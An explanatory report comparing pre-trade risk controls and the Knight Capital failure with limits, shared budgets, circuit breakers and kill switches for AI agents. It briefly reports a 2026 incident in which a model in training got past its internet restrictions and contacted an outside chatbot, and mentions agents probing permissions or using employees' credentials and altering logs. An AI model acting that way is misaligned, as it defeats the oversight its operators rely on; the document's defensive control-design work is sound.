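The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to set credit or capital thresholds in advance, for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The broker's controls must reject any order that would exceed these thresholds, so an alert after the trade is not enough. They must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that appear to be duplicates.

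These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't loosen its own limits. As an exception, customers that are registered brokers themselves may run some of the legal compliance checks, but not the financial limits. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets similar requirements for firms that trade by algorithm. Firms must limit the price, value and size of their orders and the number of messages they send, and must count every order against these limits as soon as they send it. They must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, and their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

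The EU regulation also requires an "execution throttle". After a trading strategy has run a set number of times, the system shuts off until a designated employee turns it back on. This quota never resets by itself, so it would also stop a slow loop.

The FCA Handbook's *Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, part of the UK financial regulator's rulebook, requires trading venues to run their own checks on price, value and size as a second layer of protection.

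### What happened on 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to the firm's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges.

In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, a few at a time, for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. A technician missed one server, and nobody noticed. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation.

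The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Orders for the new programme therefore triggered the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each customer's order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. Without the counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders indefinitely. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not send this information to the router.

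Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". These emails could have warned staff of the fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

The router then sent millions of child orders to fill 212 small customer orders. In about 45 minutes, it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back.

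Knight's staff made the fault worse when they tried to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and new orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so the router kept trading while technicians looked for the cause.

### Why Knight's limits did not stop the orders

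The SEC's order describes several controls that Knight already had:

| Control | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks on customers' orders before they reached the router | The fault arose later, inside the router |
| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price (9.5%) | It did not apply to orders received before the market opened, including the 212 |
| Position limits for some trading groups | They did not count outstanding orders and were not part of a firm-wide cap |
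| A $2 million limit on the account that collected the unmatched trades | Exceeding it did not block new orders |
| A screen that showed the firm's positions | It sent no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy |
| Automatic shutdown after losses | It covered only certain strategies of one trading group |

The $2 million limit came closest to being useful because it applied to the account where the unwanted trades accumulated. Those positions eventually reached $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened, but it held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

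Comparing the orders that entered the router with those that left it would also have exposed the fault. On average, the router made about 19,000 trades for each customer order. If a customer wanted 500 shares, a check at the router's exit could have blocked any child order that took the total above 500. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, now tells firms to make this comparison to keep algorithms from getting stuck in a loop.

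Rule 15c3-5 had already been in force for a year, and Knight had concluded that its controls complied. Its review mostly confirmed that existing controls worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not check whether others could send erroneous orders. It later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

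### The damage bound applied to Knight

Knight's router averaged about 89,000 trades a minute, and the final loss works out to about $115 a trade. Over 45 minutes, that gives

$115 × 89,000 × 45 ≈ $460 million

This calculation only reconstructs the actual loss, because $115 is an average and the damage bound uses the most harm one action can do. It still helps separate detection time from stopping time. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening, so most of the 45 minutes was stopping time. If Knight had disconnected the router after five minutes, the loss would have been about $51 million at the average pace, and might well have been less because the fault had not yet spread to the other seven servers.

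A firm-wide exposure cap would have stopped the router without anyone having to diagnose the fault. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute and eventually cost the firm 6.9% of their value. Applying those averages to some possible caps gives:

| Cap on unwanted positions | Time until orders stop | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
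| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
| $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | $69 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The losses under a cap would probably have been smaller than these estimates. Knight's own trading moved prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%. A smaller position would have been cheaper to unwind.

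A real cap would also have had to leave room for Knight's ordinary positions. Knight handled a tenth of the market, so a total cap of $100 million might have blocked legitimate customers every day. But even a loose limit that stopped Knight at $1 billion of unwanted positions would have prevented about 85% of the loss.

The cap would have had to add the purchases and the short sales together. If Knight had subtracted one from the other, its $6.65 billion of positions would have counted as only $350 million, and the final total would not have reached a $500 million cap. The total would also have had to be current, because with figures a minute out of date, the router could have added another $148 million before the cap took effect.

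### Limits set too loosely

A limit connected to order entry can still be too high to be effective. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports that TD Securities (USA) agreed to pay $85,000 over weak pre-trade controls between November 2021 and April 2026. For most of that time, the business belonged to Cowen, a broker that later merged into TD Securities.

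*Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* doesn't name the firm but appears to describe the same case. The firm had set one of its volume controls at 500% of a stock's average daily trading over the previous 20 days. For a stock that trades a million shares a day, the control would not trigger until volume passed five million. The firm later lowered it to 30%, or 300,000 shares in this example.

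For shares priced above $50, the firm allowed orders up to 5% away from the market price, although the exchange's guideline for clearly erroneous trades was 3%. The price check did not apply to orders that clients had amended electronically. Traders could also override some warnings, and the firm had no proper system for reviewing their decisions.

FX News Group says neither company had a relevant disciplinary record, but the other article says Cowen's settlements with four regulators in September 2023 covered some of the same faults, which the firm had said it had fixed or was fixing. Neither article mentions a trading loss, so it is hard to say how much harm the loose settings caused.

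Very high limits can stay in place for years because they rarely block anyone's work, so nobody complains. ESMA expects firms to record how often each control is triggered and to use those figures when they review the settings. A firm has good reason to test a control that never triggers by sending a deliberately faulty order, although it may be that no one has made a mistake.

A low limit can fail too, if the firm counts the wrong thing. The Standard's *SFC fines Bright Smart Securities $2.8m for internal control failures* describes a Hong Kong broker that was supposed to stop wash trades, in which the shares don't really change owner. Its staff intervened only after a second instance, but the broker counted all of a client's wash trades in one day as a single instance, so a client could make any number of them on the first day. The regulator found 1,021 pairs of wash trades, some of which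 predated this control, and fined the broker HK$2.8 million.

### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

Trading programs and AI agents both act too quickly for people to approve each step. A broker can send every order through one set of checks, just as a company can send every agent request through a gateway. Some trading firms now use AI models to generate signals that other software turns into orders, often without human involvement. ESMA expects firms to consider the risks of those signals when they set pre-trade limits.

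Knight's failure also suggests that a limit should count actions after any step that can multiply them. The checks on customers' orders were of little use because the router multiplied the orders afterwards. If an agent makes one request to "refund all affected orders" and another program turns it into 500 payments, the limit has to apply to the 500 payments.

A company can also copy the comparison between a customer's order and its child orders. For a refund agent, the payment system can refuse any refund that would bring the total refunded on an order above what the customer paid. That would stop the agent from repeatedly refunding the same order in full, but it would still let the agent refund a thousand customers who didn't qualify, once each.

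It is harder to set a single cap on total exposure for an AI agent than for a trading firm. Every share order has a price and a quantity, so Knight could have added up the dollar value of its positions in 154 stocks. An agent may issue a refund, email a customer, delete a file and change a password within the same minute, and only the refund has an obvious dollar value.

The company could assign a dollar value to every other action, but the cap would be only as accurate as those values. If it allows an agent $10,000 of possible harm a day and counts each exported customer record as $1, the agent can export 10,000 records a day. If a leak costs the company $50 a record, the worst daily loss is $500,000, which is 50 times the cap.

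Financial firms don't measure every limit in the same unit. For derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset), the EU regulation requires position limits in units that suit each type of instrument. A company can likewise cap the number of records an agent deletes and the number of recipients it emails. This avoids unreliable conversions between units, but the company can't add the amounts into one total, and an agent that goes wrong could reach every cap on the same day.

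Knight could sell its unwanted shares and buy back those it had sold short, so it lost only about 7% of its exposure. Many agent actions can't be reversed through a market. For example, a company can't buy back a leaked customer list, so it should count the whole list as lost when it sets its damage cap.

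## One budget for many parallel agents and sub-agents

Suppose a refund agent with a quota of 100 refunds starts five sub-agents to work through its queue. If each sub-agent gets a copy of that quota, the five can issue 500 refunds in total. At $200 a refund, the largest possible loss rises from $20,000 to $100,000, even though no agent exceeds its limit. If each sub-agent can start five more, and each of those another five, the 155 sub-agents have a combined quota of 15,500 refunds.

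A limit fails in this way whenever an agent can create more of what the gateway counts, such as processes (running copies of a program), keys or network addresses. For example, an agent that can rent servers gets a new address and another allowance with each server. Address limits also cause false trips. When fifty agents in one office share an address, one busy agent can block the other 49.

Limiting the depth of the chain is not enough, since five levels still allow 3,905 sub-agents if each agent creates five. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, sets a maximum depth of five and also requires the human owner to sign for each new sub-agent.

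### Whose budget an action uses

The gateway can apply one budget to a group of agents only if it can identify which agents belong together. Every action should therefore include the identity of the acting agent, its parent, the task and the responsible person. For a $60 refund, the record might list refund worker 3, the coordinator that started it, the job of clearing Tuesday's returns, and the head of customer service.

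The agent must not fill in this record itself. The gateway already takes the caller's identity from its credential, and the software that starts a sub-agent can record the parent and the task. *Bounded Agents* (2026) calls the full sequence from the person to the last sub-agent a principal chain. In its design, software outside the agents signs the chain when the session begins and checks it before every action. The design also sets ceilings, such as those on irreversible effects and computing cost, that can only fall from one agent to the next.

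Sub-agents can multiply a budget even when no child may have a higher ceiling than its parent. A parent with a ceiling of 100 can create five sub-agents with ceilings of 100 each, for a total of 500. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe this gap in AIP, a scheme for agent identity. Its credentials carry a dollar ceiling that shrinks as agents pass them on, but the ceiling applies to each credential separately, so other software has to keep the running total.

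The company also has to choose whose total it keeps:

| Charge by | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | The gateway can read it from every request | An agent with two credentials has two budgets, and agents that share one can block each other |
| Task | It covers all the sub-agents working on a job | An agent that can start a new task gets a new budget |
| Owner | It covers everything that one person's agents do | One runaway task can stop all of that person's other work |

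Giving each task a single budget, shared by all its sub-agents, is usually the best way to contain a single fault, because adding sub-agents doesn't raise the limit. A budget for the owner, covering all their tasks, is useful as an outer limit. For example, a manager might run three tasks, each limited to 100 refunds of up to $200, with an overall limit of 200 refunds. A fault in one task then costs at most $20,000, and a fault in all three costs at most $40,000.

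When an agent needs a person's decision, AESP also attaches the chain to the review request, so the owner can tell which agent is asking and who started that agent. The request always goes to the owner, because a parent agent may not approve a request from its own sub-agent.

### Splitting the budget or sharing it

A parent can divide its budget among its sub-agents in advance. The total stays within the limit if every agent in the tree obeys one rule:

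the agent's own spending + the budgets it gives to its children ≤ the agent's budget

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that a whole tree of agents stays within the first agent's budget, working from the bottom of the tree upwards. An agent with no children can spend only its own budget. If each child and everything below it stay within the child's budget, then the parent and everything below it stay within the parent's. Repeating this step up to the first agent covers the whole tree. Retries draw on the same budget, so replacing a failed sub-agent doesn't add to it.

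The software has to subtract each sub-agent's share from the parent agent's balance, and small errors in that subtraction can let agents exceed the limit. *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, accepted negative amounts in an early version. A parent with $10 could give a sub-agent −$5 and end up with $15. The next version fixed this.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes three ways for a parent agent to divide its budget among sub-agents: equally, by the expected difficulty of each part, or by letting them request amounts up to a cap. The parent holds back 10% to 15% for unexpected costs. If it has a budget of 100 refunds and holds back 10, an equal split gives each of five sub-agents 18. When one finishes, its unused refunds go into a common reserve for the others.

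Ye and Tan tested the method on 50 research topics, each handled by three agents in sequence, and found that the shares never added up to more than the total budget. That result was close to certain, because the software checked the sum when it gave out the shares. But one agent with a share of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it, because the monitor checked usage only between actions. Splitting the budget therefore guarantees that total usage stays within it only if each share is a hard limit, with the tokens for each call reserved beforehand.

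Even a perfectly enforced split leaves some shares unused while other agents run out. The same happens with rate limits, where one token bucket can be full and losing new tokens while jobs queue at another. *When Two is Worse Than One* (Guérin, 2019) proves that splitting a token bucket into smaller ones with the same total burst and rate never reduces the total time that jobs wait.

Suppose five sub-agents share a bucket with a burst allowance of 20 and a rate of 10 refunds a minute. If 20 refunds arrive at one sub-agent, they all go through immediately. If the budget is split equally instead, each sub-agent has a burst allowance of 4 and a rate of 2 a minute. Four of the 20 refunds then go through immediately, and the last of the other 16 waits eight minutes. The average wait for all 20 is 3.4 minutes. If the gateway refuses requests instead of queueing them, it refuses those 16 refunds,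 and each refusal is a false trip.

A common pool avoids this waste, but one sub-agent can use so much of it that the others run short. Khan ran four sub-agents at once on a shared budget of $0.05, first come, first served. They stayed within the budget, spending $0.04, but completed 11, 6, 4 and 2 calls even though none of them malfunctioned. A sub-agent stuck in a loop, issuing two refunds a second, would use up a pool of 100 refunds in 50 seconds.

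A compromise is to guarantee each sub-agent a small share and put the rest in a pool. The table compares the designs for five sub-agents and an intended total of 100 refunds:

| Design | Most refunds one faulty sub-agent can issue | Refunds left for each of the others | Most refunds in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the full quota for each | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Equal split | 20 | 20 | 100 |
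| Common pool | 100 | Possibly none | 100 |
| 10 guaranteed for each, 50 in a pool | 60 | At least 10 | 100 |

### Charging every agent up the chain

Another way to combine the designs is to count each action against the acting agent and every agent above it. Suppose the coordinator has a limit of 100 refunds and each of its five sub-agents has a limit of 40. The five limits add up to 200, but the coordinator's count includes every refund, so the group stops at 100. One faulty sub-agent can issue at most 40 refunds, which leaves at least 60 for the other four. Three faulty sub-agents could use all 100, because this design doesn't reserve a minimum for each sub-agent.

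*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that manages agents much as an operating system manages programs. The software counts each agent's resource use against that agent and all its ancestors. Before an action that could have outside effects, it can reserve the most the action could use, as a gateway does for a spending ceiling, and store the reservation in a database so that a crash doesn't erase it. If it can establish that the request never started, it releases the whole reservation. If it can't tell what happened and has no better measurement, it counts the whole reservation as used.

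The software can also save an agent's state and later start a copy from it. The copy's budget has to come out of the current parent's budget, so an agent can't gain a new allowance by copying itself.

These budgets cover things like tool calls, model calls, tokens, bytes and computing time, but not money. One recorded model call can include several attempts, so the counters don't match the provider's bill, and a company would still need a separate spending limit. Zhang tested the system mainly on unauthorised actions and recovery after crashes. The system recovered correctly in all six cases in the main crash test, but this is little evidence of how well it handles many agents competing for the same budget.

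### Two agents checking at the same moment

Agents can exceed a shared budget even when each one checks it before spending. Suppose the ceiling is $10, the agents have spent $9.20, and two of them are each about to make a call that costs $0.60.

1. Agent A reads the total, $9.20. Its call would bring the total to $9.80, so it goes ahead.
2. Agent B reads the total before A's call has finished. The total is still $9.20, so B goes ahead too.
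3. Both calls finish, and each adds $0.60. The total is now $10.40.

Either call alone would have fitted within the budget. A call to an AI model can take many seconds, so other agents have plenty of time to read the old total. With 20 agents, spending could reach $21.20.

As with any spending ceiling, the remedy is to check the total and reserve the call's cost in one indivisible step. Agent A's step raises the committed total to $9.80. Agent B's step can start only after A's ends, so it reads $9.80, computes $10.40 and rejects the call. A database can do this with a single command that adds $0.60 only if the result is no more than $10. Other agents wait only for this step, not for the call itself, so the calls can still run in parallel.

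Khan reproduced the race with three sub-agents that called a Claude model at the same time. Each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, so three calls cost 69 thousandths, which exceeded the ceiling of 60. The unprotected version checked the budget before each call and recorded the cost afterwards, and it overspent in all 30 trials. Three protected versions never overspent. One was an ordinary Python counter with a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and reserve part of it.

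| Version | Ceiling (thousandths of a cent) | Trials over the ceiling | Sub-agents admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 |
| Shared counter with a lock, in Python | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 |
| Shared counter with a lock, in Rust | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 |
| Budget split in advance, in Rust | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 |
| Budget split in advance, in Rust | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 |

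The 30 trials were nearly identical, as in Khan's test of single agents, and Khan built this test to produce the race. The test shows how the fault works, not how often it occurs in practice. The Rust counter also used a shorter prompt with much cheaper calls, although it reserved the same amount for each call.

The safe versions blocked work that the budget could have covered. Each sub-agent had to reserve 31, so the locked counter had room for only one at a time. A second could have started after the first finished, because 23 + 31 is only 54, but it would have had to wait and retry. The split version gave each sub-agent 20, less than the 31 it needed, so none could start even though the full budget would have covered two calls.

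When Khan varied the ceiling, the unprotected version went over only if the three calls together cost more than the ceiling, so a developer who tests such a program with a generous budget would miss the problem. With Khan's Rust library, the compiler rejected all three translations of the unprotected version. A company that uses Python can get the same protection from a lock, as long as every programmer remembers to use it.

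### One budget across several servers

A lock inside one program doesn't protect a budget that several gateway servers share. If two servers each store their own copy of the total, both can approve the last refund. Zhu and Wang show that the records can still look correct afterwards. Each server reads that one refund remains, issues it, and records that zero remain. When the servers later compare their copies, both show zero, although they have issued two refunds.

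A central counter can enforce the shared budget exactly. Every server must reserve part of the budget from it before each action, which usually adds a few milliseconds within one data centre and perhaps a tenth of a second between continents. That delay hardly matters for a refund. The larger risk is that all the servers depend on one counter, and have to stop or use an emergency allowance when they can't reach it.

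Leased shares reduce requests to the centre. Each server takes a block of, for example, 10 refunds from the quota of 100 and issues them without contacting the centre. When its block runs out, it takes another. The total can't exceed 100, because each refund belongs to only one block. But with four servers, one could run out while the other three still hold full blocks, so the gateway might refuse a customer even though 30 refunds remain unused. Smaller blocks leave fewer refunds unused but require more frequent requests.

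With delayed reconciliation, each server approves actions immediately and exchanges totals with the others at intervals. If n servers each handle up to r actions a second and exchange totals every d seconds, the overshoot is at most

(n − 1) × r × d

Suppose four servers each issue two refunds a second and exchange totals every 10 seconds. In the first 10 seconds, they issue 80 refunds. The exchange shows that 20 of the 100-refund quota remain, and each server issues 20 more before the next exchange. The total is 160, and the 60 refunds over the quota cost up to $12,000. The company could keep the worst case within 100 by lowering the quota to 40, but if only one server were busy, it would then stop after 40 refunds.

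| Method | Delay | Unused budget | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central counter | One request to the centre per action | None | None |
| Leased blocks of 10 | One request to the centre per 10 actions | Up to 30 refunds | None |
| Totals exchanged every 10 seconds | None | None | Up to 60 refunds |

Delayed totals are acceptable when briefly exceeding the limit does no harm, as with network traffic. *LOcAl DEcisions on Replicated States (LOADER) in programmable data planes* (2020) demonstrates a limit of 8 megabits a second shared by routers at different edges of a network. Each router reports its average traffic to the others and drops packets at random when the total is too high. When a second stream of 5 megabits a second started, both streams slowed down to fit within the limit, although they never crossed the same point in the network. Refunds need a central counter or leased shares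 because even a few extra refunds cost money.

The choice matters most when the network between the servers breaks. Suppose one refund remains that no server has leased, and two servers can't contact each other or the centre. If both must be able to approve it, they may issue two refunds. Zhu and Wang argue that no design can avoid this, because neither server can tell what the other has done. A server that has lost contact can safely spend only the share it already holds.

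### When a reply goes missing

A shared budget can also fail if the controlling software returns a worker's allowance to it too early. Zhu and Wang give the example of a budget of two payments, split evenly between two workers. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost. The software treats A as failed and returns A's allowance to the budget, and B uses it to make a second payment. A's original payment then goes through late, so the workers have made three payments on a budget of two.

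A longer timeout doesn't solve this, because a missing reply could still mean either that the payment never happened or that the confirmation is late. Leases have the same problem when they expire, because a server that stopped responding may already have sent refunds.

The amount therefore has to stay reserved until the payment system confirms the result. If the payment system has no record of the request, it must also promise to refuse that request if it arrives later. Only then can another agent safely use the money. If nobody can establish what happened, the company has to write the amount off, even though no payment may have taken place. In Zhu and Wang's design, the books must always satisfy

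available + in transfer + reserved + in doubt + spent + written off = original budget

Zhu and Wang prove that this keeps the total within the budget, provided every action passes through the gateway and the receiving service reports its results correctly. They tested the design with deliberate crashes in two programs that shared a small database, but not in a working business. The drawback is that the available budget can shrink even when no money has been spent. If five refunds of $200 remain in doubt, the agents have $1,000 less to spend until someone finds out whether the customers received them.

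## Circuit breakers that halt an agent automatically

A rate limit blocks only the actions above the limit, so a faulty agent limited to 10 refunds a minute can keep issuing refunds at that rate. A circuit breaker stops the agent altogether when a measured signal crosses a threshold.

### The three states

The terms come from electrical engineering, where current flows through a closed circuit and stops when the circuit opens. Programmers borrowed the idea for programs that call other programs. Suppose a payment system has started to fail, and every refund request hangs for 30 seconds before returning an error. A breaker between the caller and the payment system goes through three states:

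1. **Closed.** Requests pass through as normal, and the breaker counts the failures.
2. **Open.** After, say, five failures in a row, the breaker opens. It now answers every request with an immediate error and doesn't contact the payment system at all.
3. **Half-open.** After a minute, the breaker lets one trial request through. If it succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens for another minute.

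This design protects a failing service from callers that are working properly. When an agent does harm, the service is working and the caller is at fault. The payment system pays every wrongful refund without an error, so a breaker that counts errors would stay closed. Even if someone opened it by hand, it would let a trial refund through after a minute, the payment would succeed, and the breaker would close again with the agent still faulty.

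To contain an agent, a circuit breaker needs a signal that rises when the agent does harm, and a person to decide when the agent may restart.

### Signals that can trip a breaker

A jump in the action rate reveals an agent running much faster than usual, but not the slow loop of one refund every 20 seconds, which looks normal for an agent that usually issues three a minute. Errors reveal a retry loop, such as the accounting agent's 15,000 calls over one corrupted record, but not harmful actions that succeed.

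Repeated refusals can mean that an agent is looking for a way around its permissions. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends checking for them at a gateway, along with sudden spikes in call rates and unusually large data transfers. Refusals also happen repeatedly when an administrator forgets to give the agent a permission it needs. Halting the agent is then a false trip, but it does fairly little harm if the agent couldn't have finished the job anyway.

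The gateway can find identical calls by comparing each request with the agent's recent ones. Three refund requests for the same order within ten minutes are hard to justify. Forty requests for the status of a delivery may only mean that the agent is waiting, so reads need a higher threshold. An exact comparison won't catch a loop that changes a word each time.

A breaker can trip on money lost, which is the most direct measure of harm. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, announced a breaker of this kind in November 2026 for customers who let AI agents trade. The customer chooses a percentage, and if the portfolio falls by more than that, the agent can't place trades until the customer turns trading back on in the app, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). With a $10,000 portfolio and a 5% threshold, the agent's trading stops once the loss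 passes $500. The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading* reports that the check runs on Coinbase's servers and the settings require the customer's own login, so the agent can't change them.

A breaker that trips on losses acts only after the money is gone, and prices can jump well past the threshold between one trade and the next. As Coinbase describes it, the breaker only blocks new trades, so the portfolio can keep losing value afterwards. Because the threshold applies to the whole portfolio, a general fall in prices can also halt an agent that has done nothing wrong.

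### A detector that adds up small excesses

The simplest rule for the action rate is to halt the agent if it issues too many refunds in any one minute. But a single busy minute is often harmless, while a moderate excess that lasts is more suspicious. The cumulative sum, a method from industrial quality control, adds up the excess over time:

S = max(0, S + x − k)

Here x is the number of refunds in the latest minute, and k is an allowance somewhat above the normal number. The running total S starts at zero, rises in minutes with more than k refunds, and falls in minutes with fewer. The breaker trips when S rises above a threshold. S can't go below zero, so a quiet night doesn't make the breaker slower to trip in the morning.

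Suppose the agent normally issues three refunds a minute, k is 5 and the threshold is 20. In a normal minute, the formula subtracts 2 from S, so S stays at or near zero. If a fault pushes the agent to 10 refunds a minute, S rises by 5 each minute. The breaker trips in minute five, when S reaches 25, after 50 refunds worth up to $10,000. An agent that also used its burst allowance of 20 would issue 30 refunds in the first minute and trip the breaker at the end of it.

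A lower threshold stops the runaway sooner but causes more false trips. The table assumes that a healthy agent's refunds arrive independently of each other at an average of three a minute (a Poisson distribution):

| Rule for halting | When the runaway stops | Refunds by then | Average time between false trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more refunds in any one minute | Minute 1 | 10 | 15 hours |
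| S above 5 | Minute 2 | 20 | 18 hours |
| S above 10 | Minute 3 | 30 | About 3 months |
| S above 20 | Minute 5 | 50 | Thousands of years |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 20 lets through 30 more wrongful refunds, but it cuts false trips from nearly one a day to almost none. If many agents each have their own breaker, even one false trip per agent every three months could add up to several a day.

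The last column is too optimistic because real customers' requests come in clusters. If a concert is cancelled and 20 people get refunds in one minute, S rises to 15, which would trip every rule in the table except the last. A second burst of 20 within five minutes would trip the last rule too. A busy morning with six refunds a minute would also trip it, in the 21st minute.

The formula is nearly the same as that of a token bucket with a burst allowance of 20 and a rate of 5 a minute. But a token bucket allows refunds again as soon as tokens arrive, while a breaker allows nothing more until a person restarts the agent. A company can therefore combine a rate limit of 10 a minute, which allows short busy periods, with a breaker that halts the agent if a busy period lasts too long.

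If a fault keeps the agent issuing five refunds a minute, the breaker never trips, because S doesn't rise. At that rate the agent could issue 7,200 refunds in a day, so it still needs a quota.

### From the order to the stop

A circuit breaker can detect a problem and still fail to stop the agent. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours later. A refund agent issuing 10 refunds a minute could pay out another $300,000 in that time.

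On 9 November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping its research models, though it did not explicitly present the system as a response to that failure. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a service that covers every research job in which a model produces output. It works in three steps:

1. When a job starts, it gets an identifier from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
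3. If a researcher or a monitor orders a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the engines refuse its later requests, whichever model it asks for.

The model's output stops within 35 seconds of the order. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) attributes the delay to a cache. The engines handle so many requests that they store recent permissions for a short time, so an engine can act on a permission that Control Room has just withdrawn. At 10 refunds a minute, a 35-second delay allows about six more refunds. At two a second, it allows 70, worth up to $14,000.

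The 35 seconds is only part of the stopping time Ts in the damage bound, which also includes the time spent deciding whether to stop. Detection takes additional time. In the September run, Control Room could have eliminated most of the two and a half hours, but not the 15 minutes before the alert.

OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. An opinion article in Gulf News describes this as the rule for the most severe alerts. The rule makes clear that an unresolved alert should lead to a pause, which was unclear in September. But a refund agent could issue another 300 refunds during those 30 minutes, so a company whose agent moves money would do better to halt it first and investigate afterwards. Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the amount used by the models being monitored.

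Control Room acts at the inference engine so that OpenAI doesn't have to rely on each job's code to carry out a stop order. Researchers write that code themselves and change it often. The job's program may keep running, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, but it gets no further output from the model. This would not be enough for a refund agent that had already written a script to issue refunds, because the script could run without the model. The company would also have to block the refunds at the gateway.

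If Control Room fails, the engines reject all requests. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this already applied to research on the most advanced models at launch, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI, and CIOL notes that the company has not published independent tests, how many jobs it has stopped this way or how many false alerts led to a halt.

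### What a halt has to cover

If the breaker trips after 50 refunds, with 20 more in progress and 35 in a queue, stopping the agent's program still leaves 55 refunds that could cost another $11,000. Any sub-agents could add to that.

In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough, so emergency controls may have to restrict its network access and cut its connection to the systems that run its model, according to Gulf News. The NCSC also wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. For riskier uses, it recommends naming the people responsible for what an agent does, DIGIT reports. The advice is an interim blog post that the NCSC intends to replace with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

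For the refund agent, a full halt could go as follows:

1. **Close the gateway to the task.** The gateway refuses every request from the agent and its sub-agents, including requests to start new ones.
2. **Cancel the credentials.** A service that checks only the signature and expiry date will keep accepting a cancelled credential until it expires, so credentials should be short-lived.
3. **Freeze the queue.** Staff should hold the waiting refunds instead of deleting them, because some may be proper.
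4. **Stop the processes.** These include scheduled jobs, scripts and rented servers as well as the agent's own program.
5. **Trace the requests already sent.** Staff ask the payment system what happened to each one.

Staff shut down the gateway first. If they shut down the sub-agents while the coordinator is still working, the coordinator may treat them as failed and start replacements.

Step 2 doesn't cover credentials that nobody knows the agent has. US banks are studying how to detect an agent that has started using an employee's credentials, according to the Hindustan Times. They are also keeping activity records out of their agents' reach, so an agent can't alter the evidence investigators need in step 5.

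### Half-finished operations

Halting a job partway can be worse than finishing it or never starting it. Suppose a customer wants a refund for a kettle that hasn't arrived. The agent has to cancel the delivery and then pay the refund. If the breaker trips between the two steps, the customer has neither the kettle nor the money. The software should record each step before it begins and again when the result arrives, so staff can find the jobs that stopped halfway.

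The hardest case is a refund request with no recorded result. If the refund is proper, staff can safely resend the request with its original idempotency key. If the refund may be wrongful, they should look up its status instead, because resending could trigger the payment they are trying to prevent.

Staff can sometimes undo a finished step with a compensating action, a new action that offsets the earlier one. For example, they could reinstate a cancelled delivery. Other steps are harder to offset. A second email can correct the first but not recall it, and a customer who received $200 by mistake may have spent it.

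During a halt, the gateway refuses the agent's requests, so staff need a separate credential to run compensating actions. That credential needs its own limits, because a faulty recovery script could otherwise charge thousands of customers for refunds they never received.

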